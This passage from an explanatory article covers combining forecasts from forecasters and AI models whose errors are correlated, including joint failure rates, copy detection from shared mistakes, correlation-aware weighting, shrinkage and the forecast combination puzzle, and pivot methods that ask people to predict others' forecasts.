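| All three wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Majority right | 90 | 70 |
| At least one right | 90 | 100 |

Group A's majority is right on 90 questions, more than any single member, while Group B's is right on only 70, fewer than any single member. Yet for every question, at least one member of Group B has the right answer. Comparing forecasters two at a time would not reveal any difference between the groups.

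Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that, with three or more members, accuracy and pairwise correlations also don't determine the all-fail rate, which is how often every member is wrong at once. That rate is 10% in Group A and zero in Group B. A vote, or any other method that selects one of the members' answers, is wrong whenever all the members are, so its accuracy can't exceed 100% minus the all-fail rate. A simple average of probabilities has a similar limit because it can't be closer to the outcome than the closest member.

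Chen found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, on the benchmark MATH-500. A bell-curve model like the one above, fitted to the correlations between pairs, predicted 2.1%. Giving every pair its own correlation raised the prediction only to 2.3%. With so few joint failures, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%, but even 3% is above both predictions. Some of the 17 failures may also be due to mistakes in the answer key.

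Chen's explanation is that all the models fail on the same few questions. Suppose this happens on 5% of questions, and on the rest each model is independently wrong 10% of the time. Two models would then fail together on about 6% of questions, and ten would still fail together on 5%. But in the bell-curve model, the rate at which all the models fail together falls towards zero as the group grows, unless the latent correlation is 1. On MATH-500, the gap between the predicted and actual rates grew with the number of models.

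Turkmen and colleagues found that a bell-curve model reproduced the joint errors of their 12 models well. This may be compatible with Chen's finding, because the gap Chen found is small in small groups, and yes/no medical questions may be less likely to mislead every model at once.

The form of the question also matters. Chen gave models 79 difficult science questions. When the models could choose from a list of answers, at least one got each question right, but when they had to write their own, all of them failed on ten questions. With dozens of models and only a few options, at least one is likely to pick the right answer by luck, so multiple-choice tests can hide joint failures. However, the written version was harder in general, and a panel of five AI models marked it, so errors shared by the markers could have affected the result.

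### Votes that lose to the best member

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 AI models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

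Voting still beat choosing a model at random, which would have been right only about 75% of the time. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority of the 15 would have been right on about 98% of questions, despite their unequal accuracy. Shared errors explain why the vote fell so far short of that. However, two of the five questions that every model missed were unfair. One was about a document the models hadn't seen, and Manrique and colleagues classed the other as ambiguous.

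Kohli's panel was right 72.0% of the time on one set of questions, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On another set, the panel was right 77.7% of the time and its best member 84.2%. Chen tested all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models. On a difficult benchmark, the majority answer was on average ten percentage points less accurate than the group's best member.

These comparisons slightly overstate how good the best member is, because the researchers identified it from the same questions. Someone who had to choose a model beforehand might have picked a worse one, and a vote offers some protection against that.

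Voting worked better when Chen limited it to models of similar accuracy. Errors were less correlated across three answers from different models (0.42) than across three answers from the single best model (0.80), and the majority answer from the different models was right about 2.7 percentage points more often. On another benchmark, where the models' errors were more alike, the advantage was 2 points and could have been due to chance.

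## Can copying be detected from the answers alone?

Answers alone can often reveal copying, provided there are many ways to be wrong. If two people make the same unusual mistake, they probably got it from one place, whereas they may give the same right answer because both know it. Yes/no questions provide much weaker clues, so researchers who study forecasts also look at exact probabilities, the timing of updates and the distance from the consensus.

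### Tracing manuscripts by their mistakes

Many ancient texts survive only as handwritten copies of copies. Textual critics, who try to reconstruct the lost originals, compare errors to work out which manuscripts are related. Two manuscripts that contain the same correct sentence may each have inherited it from the original by a separate route, but if both leave out the same line, one scribe probably skipped it and later scribes copied the omission. Critics give little weight to slips that many scribes would make on their own, such as writing a short word twice.

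Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, applied similar reasoning to websites that publish conflicting facts. Suppose two sources are each right 80% of the time, and each question has ten possible wrong answers, all equally tempting. If the sources are independent, both give the right answer on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions. Both give the same wrong answer on only 10 × 0.02² = 0.4%. If one source instead copies the other on 80% of questions, the figures change as follows:

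| | If independent | If one copies 80% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same right answer | 64% | 76.8% | 1.2 |
| Same wrong answer | 0.4% | 16.1% | 40 |
| Different answers | 35.6% | 7.1% | 0.2 |

One shared wrong answer is therefore about as much evidence of copying as 20 shared right answers. For example, if two sources agree on 16 of 20 questions and all 16 shared answers are right, the record favours independence by 34 to 1. If two of the 16 are wrong, it favours copying by 33 to 1.

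In general, if *c* is the share of answers copied, *ε* the error rate of both sources and *n* the number of possible wrong answers, a shared wrong answer favours copying by

1 − *c* + *cn*/*ε*

to 1. The ratio rises with the number of ways to be wrong, and also with the accuracy of the sources, because accurate sources rarely make the same mistake by chance.

The formula overstates the evidence if some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose 70% of all mistakes go to one tempting answer and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine wrong answers. Sharing the tempting mistake favours copying by only 6 to 1, while sharing one of the other mistakes favours it by 120 to 1.

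Even a high ratio may not be enough to show copying when an observer checks every pair in a large group. A league of 100 forecasters contains 4,950 pairs. If five of them involve copying, a pair with a ratio of 33 to 1 has only about a 3% chance of being one of the five.

### Estimating truth and copying together

To count shared mistakes, an observer has to know which answers are wrong. Forecasts can eventually be checked against outcomes, but often nobody has checked the facts on websites. A mistake that enough sites copy becomes the majority answer, so the observer can't simply take the majority answer as true.

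Dong and colleagues therefore estimate the truth and the copying together:

1. For each pair of sources, estimate the chance that one copies the other, allowing for doubt about which answers are right.
2. Count the votes for each answer, giving less weight to votes that are probably copies.
3. Use the results to re-estimate how accurate each source is, and give accurate sources more weight.
4. Repeat with the new estimates until they settle.

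Suppose three sources give the same answer, each pair has a 40% chance of being linked, and copiers copy 80% of their answers. The first source gets a full vote. The second gets 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68 of a vote and the third gets 0.68², or 0.46, so the three together count as about 2.1 votes.

The paper illustrates the method with five sources that list the employers of five database researchers. Only one source is right about all five, and two others copy a source that is wrong about three. The majority is wrong about the same three. Scoring the sources against the majority would therefore give the copied source and one of its copiers perfect records, and the only fully correct source two out of five. The algorithm identified all five employers correctly. It estimated the correct source's accuracy at 97% and the copied source's at 40%, compared with true figures of 100% and 40%.

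The researchers also tested the method on listings from 877 online bookshops showing who wrote 1,263 computer science books, and checked the results for 100 of the books against their covers. The majority answer was right for 71 of them. Allowing for copying raised this to 83, and allowing for the bookshops' accuracy as well raised it to 87. Allowing for accuracy alone gave 79. The researchers had no record of which bookshops copied, so the test shows that the method finds better answers, but not that it correctly identifies copiers.

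Simulations suggest that partial copiers can escape detection. The researchers added a group of sources to 25 ordinary ones, and everyone in the group gave the same false answer to one question. When the group copied all their other answers from one member, the algorithm did not accept the false answer even with 1,000 of them. When they copied only half of their other answers and picked the rest at random, six of them were enough to get the false answer accepted.

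### Who copied whom

A shared mistake shows that two sources are linked, but not which of them made it first. Differences in accuracy can help identify the copier. Suppose two forecasters give identical answers to 100 questions, and 90 of the answers are right. On questions that only one of them answered, the first forecaster is right 90% of the time and the second 60%. The shared answers match the first forecaster's usual accuracy, so the second probably copied. This comparison doesn't help if the two are equally accurate on their own.

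Copied answers can also differ in style from a source's own. In *Global Detection of Complex Copying Relationships Between Sources* (2010), Dong, Berti-Equille and colleagues give the example of a bookshop that lists some authors first name first and others last name first, because it took its listings from two other shops. A forecaster who normally rounds to the nearest 5% might leave a similar trace by saying 37% whenever somebody else has just said it.

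Timing is often the best clue, since nobody can copy an answer that doesn't exist yet. In *Truth Discovery and Copying Detection in a Dynamic World*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava recorded restaurant listings on 12 websites every week for about two months. They looked for copying by modeling whether one site's changes tended to follow another's. The model also accounts for how quickly and accurately each site usually updates, because a slow but independent site would also tend to change after the others.

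The researchers found signs of copying in 12 of the 66 pairs of websites. One of the apparent copiers, FoodBuzz, had added restaurants after they closed. Such late additions are especially strong evidence of copying, because a site that checked for itself would have had little reason to add a closed restaurant. Again, the researchers didn't know the real relationships between the sites.

### Yes/no questions and probabilities

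A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so independent sources that are both wrong always agree. In the example of two sources that are each right 80% of the time, a shared wrong answer on a yes/no question favours copying by 4.2 to 1 instead of 40 to 1. Getting the same evidence of copying takes a little more than twice as many questions. Even 4.2 is too high if some questions are harder than others, because independent sources will then share more mistakes.

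The restaurant study simulated this problem with items that were each either open or closed. The researchers gave a method a score of 1 if it flagged every copier and nobody else. Methods that looked at the answers at only one moment averaged 0.25 or less. When the researchers used the full history of updates, they correctly identified more than 95% of copiers, except when the sources missed most changes.

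Forecasters usually give probabilities, which carry more information than a yes or no. An exact match on an unusual number suggests copying, much as a rare shared mistake does. Suppose independent forecasters would give the same whole percentage on one question in 16, and a copier repeats the other's number 80% of the time and otherwise answers independently. A match then favours copying by 13 to 1. On a question so predictable that independent forecasters would match half the time, as when a market price is close to 0% or 100%, a match favours copying by only 1.8 to 1.

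An observer can also check whether one forecaster's updates regularly follow another's. Updates that the news doesn't explain are the most useful. If two forecasters both raise their estimates after an election poll, they may both have read it. If one mistypes 80% as 8% and the other drops to 8% an hour later, copying is much more likely.

### Leaning towards or away from the consensus

Economists say forecasters herd when they move their estimates closer to the consensus than accuracy justifies. Forecasts may also cluster because forecasters share information.

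In *Who herds?*, Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006) developed a test that allows for shared information and applied it to financial analysts' forecasts of company earnings. Suppose the consensus is $2.00 a share and an analyst's evidence justifies $2.20. If the analyst reports $2.20, actual earnings should be above the forecast about as often as below it. If the analyst herds and reports $2.10, earnings will be above the forecast more than half the time. If the analyst exaggerates and reports $2.30, earnings will be below it more than half the time.

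The directions are reversed for forecasts below the consensus. The test averages how often forecasts above the consensus are too high and how often forecasts below it are too low. An average of 50% suggests honest forecasts, a lower average suggests herding, and a higher one suggests exaggeration.

Averaging the two sides protects the test from surprises that affect everyone. Suppose an unexpected boom pushes earnings above 70% of all forecasts. Forecasts above the consensus are then too high only 30% of the time, which looks like herding, and forecasts below it are too low 70% of the time, which looks like exaggeration, but the two rates still average 50%.

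Bernhardt and colleagues found that analysts' earnings forecasts differ from the consensus by more than their private information justifies, which is the opposite of herding. Jegadeesh and Kim (2010), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, concluded that analysts do herd when they recommend stocks. Share prices reacted more strongly when a new recommendation moved away from the consensus than when it moved closer, which suggests that investors expect herding and so give less weight to recommendations that move toward the consensus. The two results are compatible, since analysts may behave differently when they forecast earnings and when they recommend stocks.

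*Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?* (Clements, 2018) shows that tests for herding can also give false signals, even if forecasters ignore each other. If a forecaster's estimates differ from the consensus only because of random mistakes, estimates above the consensus will usually be too high and those below it too low, exactly as if the forecaster were exaggerating the difference. Forecasters who update their information only occasionally can also produce false signals, because the consensus contains news they haven't used yet. Clements applied such tests to US forecasts of inflation and economic growth from 1981 to 2013 and concluded that the results didn't support herding.

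These tests aren't designed to catch someone who copies the consensus exactly, because that forecaster has no departures from it to compare with the outcome. A forecaster who gives other people's views exactly the weight they deserve also passes, even though the forecasts partly reflect those people's work.

The same idea works for probabilities. Suppose a forecaster says 70% whenever the consensus is 60%. The forecaster has moved too little from the consensus if those events happen 75% of the time, and too far if they happen 65% of the time. But it would take more than 300 such questions to distinguish 75% from 70% with reasonable confidence.

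### Family trees of climate models

Climate scientists often average the projections of many models, giving each equal weight, although some models share large amounts of code. Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, tested whether these relationships can be detected from the models' outputs.

One study measured how much each pair of climate models differed in simulated temperature or rainfall across the globe and over time. It then built a family tree using hierarchical clustering, which joins the most similar models into groups, then joins the most similar groups, and so on. Models from the same institution tended to be close together in the tree, as did successive versions of one model and models that used versions of the same atmospheric component.

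Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013) extended this work to a newer generation of models in *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there*. They found that most were strongly tied to their predecessors and that some also shared ideas and code with other models.

Climate models are a better check on the method than bookshops, because researchers can trace much of the models' ancestry independently. Eos, a news magazine for earth scientists, describes a later study by Kuma and colleagues that used computer code to trace the relationships among 167 models. The study found 12 main families, whose members tended to give similar estimates of important climate properties.

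A family tree based on outputs can still mislead, because accurate climate models, like accurate forecasters, will resemble each other even if they share no code. Knutti and colleagues found that the newer models agreed better with observations than the older ones, so some of the similarity among newer models may come from accuracy. As with manuscripts, shared errors are better evidence of shared ancestry.

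### Predicting which AI models will fail together

Comparing AI models' mistakes requires questions with known answers. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (September 2026), Tieman and Markou tried to predict shared mistakes from how models write. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts, then checked which pairs chose the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks.

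They measured similarity with file compression, which saves space by exploiting repeated patterns. If two texts have a lot in common, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one alone. The distance between texts *x* and *y* is

(*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))) / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)),

where *C* is the compressed size and *xy* is the two texts joined together. If the texts take up 1,000 and 1,200 bytes separately and 1,500 together, the distance is 500/1,200, or 0.42. If they take up 2,100 together, it is 0.92.

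Texts can also seem similar just because they have the same length or use the same characters. To correct for this, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes in each response, repeated the measurement and removed the part of the original distance that the distance between the shuffled texts could explain. The remaining distance reflects how models order their text.

Pairs of models whose writing differed more shared fewer wrong answers, with an average correlation of −0.22 after the researchers allowed for the models' accuracy and how similar their responses were in meaning. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but it explains only about 5% of the variation between pairs. It weakened to −0.13 and −0.11 when they used two better measures of meaning. It strengthened to between −0.25 and −0.28 when they removed each model's general tendencies, leaving only what was specific to each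 pair.

Tieman and Markou also used the measure to choose teams of five models. Majority votes by the most diverse teams were wrong on 11.4% of questions, compared with 12.7% for other teams of similar ability. That is a useful gain for a method that compares the models' writing without benchmark answers. The measure can't be used to tell whether two models write alike because of similar training or because one learned from the other's output.

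### When a common source looks like copying

If two forecasters both copy a third, they will share that forecaster's mistakes even if they have never seen each other's work. A method that compares one pair at a time may then flag them as having copied each other.

If the third forecaster's answers are available, comparing all three records can resolve this. Suppose two followers share 30 unusual answers. If all 30 also appear in the third forecaster's record, a common source can explain the match. If none do, the followers must be linked in some other way.

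Dong and colleagues tested this approach on 18 weather websites, using a list of 14 pairs that were probably linked. Comparing each pair in isolation flagged 38 links, 12 of them on the list. Taking the other sites into account reduced this to 14 flagged links, 11 of them on the list. The test probably makes both methods look more accurate than they are, because the researchers had inferred nine of the 14 pairs partly from how much data the sites shared.

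The approach also assumes that every relevant source is in the data. Suppose two forecasters never see each other's answers, but each independently takes a random 90% of their own answers from the same private newsletter. Both use the newsletter on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of questions. If the newsletter and both forecasters are equally accurate and tend to make the same kinds of mistakes, the two forecasters' answers will match exactly as often as if one had copied the other on 81% of questions. Asking more questions can't distinguish between the two explanations.

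The times of two people's forecasts might help distinguish copying from a shared source. Someone who copies always answers after the person they copy, whereas if two people read the same newsletter, sometimes one and sometimes the other may answer first. But if one of them always reads the newsletter a day late, the timing will look like copying.

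## How should trust weights be corrected for dependence?

Someone who knows that two forecasters tend to make the same mistakes can adjust for this when combining forecasts, even without knowing whether one copies the other. They can change the trust weights, which set how much each forecaster contributes to the combined forecast. The best weights depend on the size of the forecasters' errors and on how those errors are related. But most records are too short to show these relationships clearly, so the weights that are best in theory often do worse in practice than a simple average.

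### Why accuracy isn't enough

Suppose Ella, Finn and Grace are equally accurate, each with an error variance of 100. Ella's and Finn's errors have a correlation of 0.9, and Grace's are independent of both. Weights based on accuracy alone give each of them a third, and the combined forecast has an error variance of 53.3. Leaving Finn out and averaging the other two lowers it to 50, because two thirds of the weight no longer goes to forecasts with largely the same errors.

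The best weights depend on how each person's error moves with the error of the combined forecast, measured by the covariance of the two errors (their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations). If Grace's covariance is lower than Ella's, moving a little weight from Ella to Grace makes the combined forecast more accurate. At the best weights no such move helps, so all three covariances must be equal.

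Let Ella and Finn each have a weight of *x* and Grace a weight of *y*. The covariance of Ella's error with the combined error is 100*x* + 90*x* = 190*x*, and that of Grace's error is 100*y*. Setting these equal gives *y* = 1.9*x*. The weights must add up to 1, so Ella and Finn get 0.26 each and Grace gets 0.49. The error variance falls to 48.7.

Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, introduced this approach and applied it to two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers. If the error variances are σ₁² and σ₂² and the covariance is *c*, the first forecast's weight is

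(σ₂² − *c*) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2*c*).

For any number of forecasters, let **Σ** be the table of all their variances and covariances, and **1** a column of ones. The best weights are then

**w** = **Σ**⁻¹**1** / (**1**ᵀ**Σ**⁻¹**1**).

In *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, Winkler (1981) derived the same weights from a model in which the errors follow a joint bell curve. The formula assumes that nobody's forecasts are consistently too high or too low.

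### Zero and negative weights

Suppose a follower copies a source and adds random noise. If the source's error variance is 100 and the noise variance is 44, the follower's error variance is 144. The covariance between their errors is 100, because they share only the source's error. The follower's weight is therefore (100 − 100)/44, which is zero. The follower may have a respectable score, but someone who already has the source's forecast should ignore the follower's.

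A weight of zero doesn't always identify the copier. If the follower instead averages the source's forecast with an equally accurate, independent judgment of their own, the follower's error variance and the covariance are both 50. The source gets a weight of zero because the follower's forecast already includes it in the right proportion. If the follower copies exactly, the formula has no single answer, since only the total weight of the two identical forecasts matters.

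Weights can also be negative. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, show that with two forecasts this happens when the error correlation is higher than the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger one. For the noisy follower, that limit is 10/12, or 0.83. This table keeps the same two variances and changes only the correlation:

| Error correlation | Source's weight | Follower's weight |
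|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 0.83 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 1.29 | −0.29 |
| 0.95 | 1.88 | −0.88 |

With a correlation of 0.9, the follower exaggerates the source's errors. When the source is 10 too high, the follower is on average 10.8 too high. So when the follower's forecast is higher than the source's, that suggests the source is too high. If the source forecasts 60 and the follower forecasts 67, the best combined forecast is 58.

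This hint helps little, lowering the error variance only from 100 to 97.7. The weights are also very sensitive to the correlation. Someone who mistook a correlation of 0.8 for 0.95 would give the follower a large negative weight instead of a small positive one.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, tested these weights on forecasts of US economic growth from four leading econometric models. The models' errors had correlations of between 0.82 and 0.96. The researchers estimated the best weights from the previous 20 forecasts, used them for the next one, and repeated this through the 1970s and early 1980s. Every simpler method in this table did better:

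| Method | Average reduction in squared error compared with the estimated best weights |
|---|---|
| Simple average | 17.6% |
| Weights based on accuracy, ignoring correlations | 17.4% |
| All the weight on whichever model was best last time | 12.2% |
| Estimated best weights, with the result kept within the range of the four forecasts | 6.9% |

When Clemen and Winkler estimated the weights from only five past forecasts, some of the combined forecasts were absurd. In one case, the four models predicted growth between 3.3% and 8.5%. The estimated weights ranged from −2.4 to 3.4 and produced a forecast of −9.0%. Actual growth was 6.8%, and the simple average of the four forecasts was 6.7%.

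The economists James Stock and Mark Watson later named this pattern the forecast combination puzzle. According to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), it has appeared repeatedly since the 1980s. In the M4 competition, a large forecasting contest, a simple average came third on yearly data, and the median of four simple methods came sixth overall.

Claeskens and colleagues attribute the puzzle to noise in the estimated weights. If the weights are independent of the forecasts being combined, this noise increases the combined forecast's error by the variance of the weight times the variance of the gap between the two forecasts. Equal weights aren't estimated, so they don't add this error.

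A standard result from regression shows how large the cost is. With *m* forecasters and *n* past questions, estimating the weights raises the expected squared error by a share of

(*m* − 1) / (*n* − *m*),

provided that errors follow a bell curve, questions are independent and the correlations don't change. With four models and 20 past forecasts, that is 19%. Clemen and Winkler's estimated weights had about a fifth more squared error than the simple average, roughly what we would expect if the true best weights had been no better than equal ones.

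For Ella, Finn and Grace, the true best weights are better than equal ones, but estimated weights can be expected to beat equal ones only after about 24 past questions. Yes/no questions require far more, roughly 700 if the three typically misjudge an event's true chance by ten percentage points, with the same correlations as before, and the true chance is always 20% or 80%. The unpredictable outcome adds the same amount to everyone's squared error, which leaves the best weights unchanged but makes them much harder to estimate.

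Estimated weights do better when forecasters differ greatly in accuracy. In simulations by Claeskens and colleagues with 30 past observations, estimating the best weights raised the error variance by 3–4% compared with equal weights when two forecasts were equally accurate, but cut it by up to about 15% when one was much worse than the other. Estimating the weights while ignoring the correlation between the forecasts' errors worked nearly as well in the second case and added almost no error variance in most other cases.

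*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) disputes that noisy weights explain the puzzle, arguing that uncertainty in the underlying models can easily swamp any difference due to the weights. This may conflict less with Claeskens and colleagues than it appears to, because the argument applies best to long records, where estimating the weights adds little error. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) adds that relationships between forecasts can change, so even well-estimated weights go out of date.

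Equal weights are sometimes the best ones. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition, which is that the sum of a forecaster's error variance and their error covariances with all the others must be the same for every forecaster. Ten equally accurate forecasters whose errors all have a correlation of 0.6 with each other meet this condition, even though their average is worth fewer than two independent opinions. Changing the weights helps only when some forecasters are more dependent, or less accurate, than others.

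### Shrinking weights and capping groups

A simple remedy is to move the estimated weights part of the way back towards equality, which statisticians call shrinkage. Moving halfway keeps three quarters of the possible gain and cuts the cost of estimation to a quarter. For Ella, Finn and Grace, the expected error variances are:

| Weights | Estimated from 20 questions | Estimated from 100 questions |
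|---|---|---|
| Equal | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Estimated best weights | 54.4 | 49.7 |
| Halfway between the two | 51.3 | 50.1 |
| True best weights | 48.7 | 48.7 |

Clemen and Winkler shrank their weights toward equal weights by adding imaginary past data in which all four models were equally accurate and equally correlated. When they gave the imaginary data as much influence as the real data, the squared error for one-quarter forecasts of growth in money terms fell from 25.3 to 19.2, compared with 18.2 for the simple average. Across all their tests, shrinkage did about as well as the simple average.

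Feng and colleagues choose the amount of shrinkage from the data. They combined 13 predictors of US share returns, and for forecasts one month ahead their method shrank the weights almost all the way to equal. It beat a forecast based on the historical average, while equal weights and estimated best weights both did worse than that forecast in some tests. For forecasts one or two years ahead, methods closer to the estimated best weights did best. The gains were smaller when they extended the data to the end of 2024.

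Another remedy is to limit the total weight of a group whose members are likely to err together, such as AI models from the same developer. If Ella and Finn share half the weight and Grace gets the other half, the error variance is 48.75, almost exactly the lowest possible. This requires knowing only that Ella and Finn belong to the same group, not how correlated their errors are. Clemen and Winkler suggest something similar, treating forecasters as interchangeable only with others of their own type.

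A cap on a group's combined weight can give too much weight to someone outside the group merely for being different. Suppose ten forecasters each have an error variance of 100 and an error correlation of 0.6, and an eleventh is independent. If the eleventh is as accurate as the others, capping the ten at half the total weight lowers the error variance of the combined forecast from 53.7 under equal weights to 41. If the eleventh's error variance is 250, the same cap raises the combined variance from 55 to 78.5, which is worse than ignoring the eleventh.

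The review describes a method that guards against this in two steps. It first removes forecasts that do worse than a simple benchmark, then excludes pairs whose errors are highly correlated. A user can then average the remaining forecasts.

### How climate scientists weight related models

Climate scientists can't score forecasts of warming at the end of this century, so they can't calculate how the models' errors in those forecasts are correlated. They can still compare the models' simulations of recent decades with observations and with each other. Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance*, used both comparisons to weight 33 models. Before rescaling so that the weights add up to 1, model *i* gets

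*wᵢ* = exp(−(*Dᵢ*/σ_D)²) / (1 + Σ exp(−(*Sᵢⱼ*/σ_S)²)).

*Dᵢ* is the model's distance from observations and *Sᵢⱼ* is its distance from model *j*. The sum covers all the other models. The numerator shrinks as the model fits the observations less well, and the denominator grows with each other model that is close to it. The constants σ_D and σ_S set how near a model must be to count as close to the observations and to another model, respectively.

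Suppose three models fit the observations equally well, two are identical and the third is completely different. The denominator is 2 for each of the identical models and 1 for the third, so the rescaled weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. If the first two are merely similar, with a term of 0.9 instead of 1 for the pair, the weights are 0.26, 0.26 and 0.49. These are the same as the best weights for Ella, Finn and Grace, with similarity replacing error correlation.

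Brunner and colleagues set σ_S using repeated runs of the same model with slightly different starting conditions. These runs are known copies, so the distances between them show how much two copies can differ by chance. If σ_S is too small, every model looks independent, and if it is too large, every model looks like a copy. Either way, all models are treated the same. Someone weighting AI forecasters could calibrate a similarity measure the same way, by asking one model the same questions repeatedly.

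With high greenhouse gas emissions, the weighted models projected average warming of 3.7 °C by the end of the century, compared with 4.1 °C for the unweighted models. The likely range was 13% narrower. When the researchers treated older models as the truth and tried to predict their future climate, weighting improved the forecasts by about 17%. Weighting lowered the average warming because some models that projected high warming fitted past observations poorly, so the drop isn't evidence that correcting for dependence matters.

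Some researchers instead give more weight to models close to the average, treating agreement as a sign of reliability. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) reports that equal weighting, or "model democracy", persists despite growing evidence against it. It also reports that there is no consensus on a general way to use observations of today's climate to narrow projections.

### When the correlation is unknown

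Sometimes a user knows how accurate each forecaster is but nothing about how their errors are related. Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann (1997) proposed a method called covariance intersection for this problem. Engineers use it when several sensors share estimates and the same measurement may arrive by more than one route.

If two forecasts of a quantity, *x*₁ and *x*₂, have error variances *V*₁ and *V*₂, the method chooses a number *ω* between 0 and 1 and reports an error variance *V*, where

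1/*V* = *ω*/*V*₁ + (1 − *ω*)/*V*₂.

The combined forecast is *V*(*ωx*₁/*V*₁ + (1 − *ω*)*x*₂/*V*₂). Its true error variance is never higher than *V*, whatever the correlation.

For a single quantity, the *ω* that gives the lowest *V* puts all the weight on the more accurate forecaster, because adding the less accurate one isn't guaranteed to help if their errors might be perfectly correlated. The method is more useful when several quantities matter together.

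Suppose a user wants to forecast the sum of economic growth and inflation. One adviser has an error variance of 1 for growth and 4 for inflation, and the other has the reverse. Each adviser's two errors are uncorrelated, but the user doesn't know how one adviser's errors correlate with the other's. Relying on one adviser for both figures gives the sum an error variance of 5. Taking each figure from the better adviser gives 2 if the two advisers' errors are uncorrelated, but 4 if they are perfectly correlated.

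With *ω* at 0.5, covariance intersection gives 80% of the weight to the better adviser on each figure and guarantees an error variance of no more than 3.2 for the sum. If the advisers are independent, the true variance is 1.6, half the guaranteed limit. The limit is higher because it has to hold for every possible correlation.

### Asking forecasters about each other

For groups without a track record, *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared* (Palley and Soll, 2019) proposes asking each member for their own forecast and their prediction of the others' average forecast. People with private evidence know that others may not have it, so their predictions of the others stay closer to the information that everyone shares. The gap between the average forecast and the average prediction therefore shows which way the shared information has pulled the group.

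In the earlier growth example, the public figure was 2%, and the truth and the average of the private evidence were both 4%. Honest forecasts averaged 3%, halfway between the two. A forecaster's best guess at other people's private evidence is their own forecast, which is 3% on average. They therefore expect the others' forecasts to average 2.5%, halfway between 2% and 3%.

Let *f* be the average forecast and *g* the average prediction of the others. The simplest correction, called the minimal pivot, moves the average forecast away from *g* by the size of the gap between them:

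*f* + (*f* − *g*) = 2*f* − *g*.

Here it gives 3.5%, which removes half the error. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, proposes moving twice as far, to 3*f* − 2*g*, which gives exactly 4%. The right distance depends on how much private evidence people have:

| Weight that private evidence deserves | Average forecast | Average prediction of others | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
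| 20% | 2.4% | 2.08% | 2.72% | 3.04% |
| 50% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| 80% | 3.6% | 3.28% | 3.92% | 4.24% |

The neutral pivot overshoots in the last row but is still closer to the truth than the simple average. Rilling proves that, under the model's assumptions, moving a large group's estimate by up to twice the gap never makes it less accurate on average than the simple average, but moving it further can.

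Both pivots had smaller errors than the simple average in all 12 sets of experimental data that Rilling analysed. In one experiment by Palley and Soll, participants estimated how often a biased coin lands heads after seeing some flips shown to everyone and others shown only to them. The simple average typically missed by 7.5 percentage points and either pivot by 5.3. For early-round games in a college basketball tournament, the typical error fell only from 0.434 to 0.431. On trivia questions and estimates of calories and grocery prices, moving the average by at least three times the gap would have been best, so even the neutral pivot often moved it too little.

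Researchers have also used the same two answers in other ways:

- *Knowledge weighting.* Palley and Satopää (2023), in *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem*, adjust each person's weight according to how the weighted group's predictions of others compare with what the others actually said. This beat the minimal pivot in 11 of the 12 sets of data.
- *Surprising overshoot.* Peker (2022), in *Extracting the collective wisdom in probabilistic judgments*, counts how many people's predictions of the others are above the actual average. If 30% are, the method chooses the forecast at the 70th percentile. It was the most accurate method in four sets of data, but in later rounds of the basketball tournament it did slightly worse than the simple average.

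The neutral pivot did poorly in groups of about five people, because the gap is calculated from two averages that are both noisy in small samples. Neither pivot significantly beat the simple average in a coin experiment where everyone with extra evidence had seen the same extra flips. The minimal pivot also helped less when a coin was heavily biased towards heads or tails. Palley and Soll found that people's own forecasts and their predictions of others' forecasts both drifted towards 50%, perhaps because people expect coins to be fair.

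If forecasters have no private evidence, they will expect everyone to agree with them, and the gap will be zero however wrong they are. It will also be close to zero if they can see the group's current average, as on many forecasting sites. So a user has to ask both questions before showing forecasters each other's answers.

### Choosing AI models by what they add

When each extra model costs money, choosing which models to consult may matter more than refining their trust weights. Turkmen and colleagues prove that if models' errors are independent, the best team consists of the most accurate models. For dependent models, their method starts with the most accurate one and repeatedly adds the model whose answer would most reduce uncertainty about the truth, given the answers already available.

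On the medical questions described earlier, Turkmen and colleagues found that this method's five-model teams were wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. In one run, the method chose two OpenAI models and one each from Alibaba, Moonshot and Google, while choosing by accuracy alone would have included four OpenAI models. The latent correlation between models was 0.7 to 0.8 within a family and around 0.4 to 0.5 across families.

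A method that put more emphasis on avoiding similar answers did worse. Its second and third choices were right only about 66% of the time, and its error rate levelled off at around 17.3%.

The advantage also faded as teams grew. Twelve models can give 4,096 combinations of yes/no answers, and the researchers had only about 6,700 questions for learning what each combination meant. On general knowledge questions, a team of four models was wrong 14.4% of the time, while a team of all 13 was wrong 17.1%. Adding models made the team worse for much the same reason that estimated weights lose to simple averages.

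### How weights encourage copying

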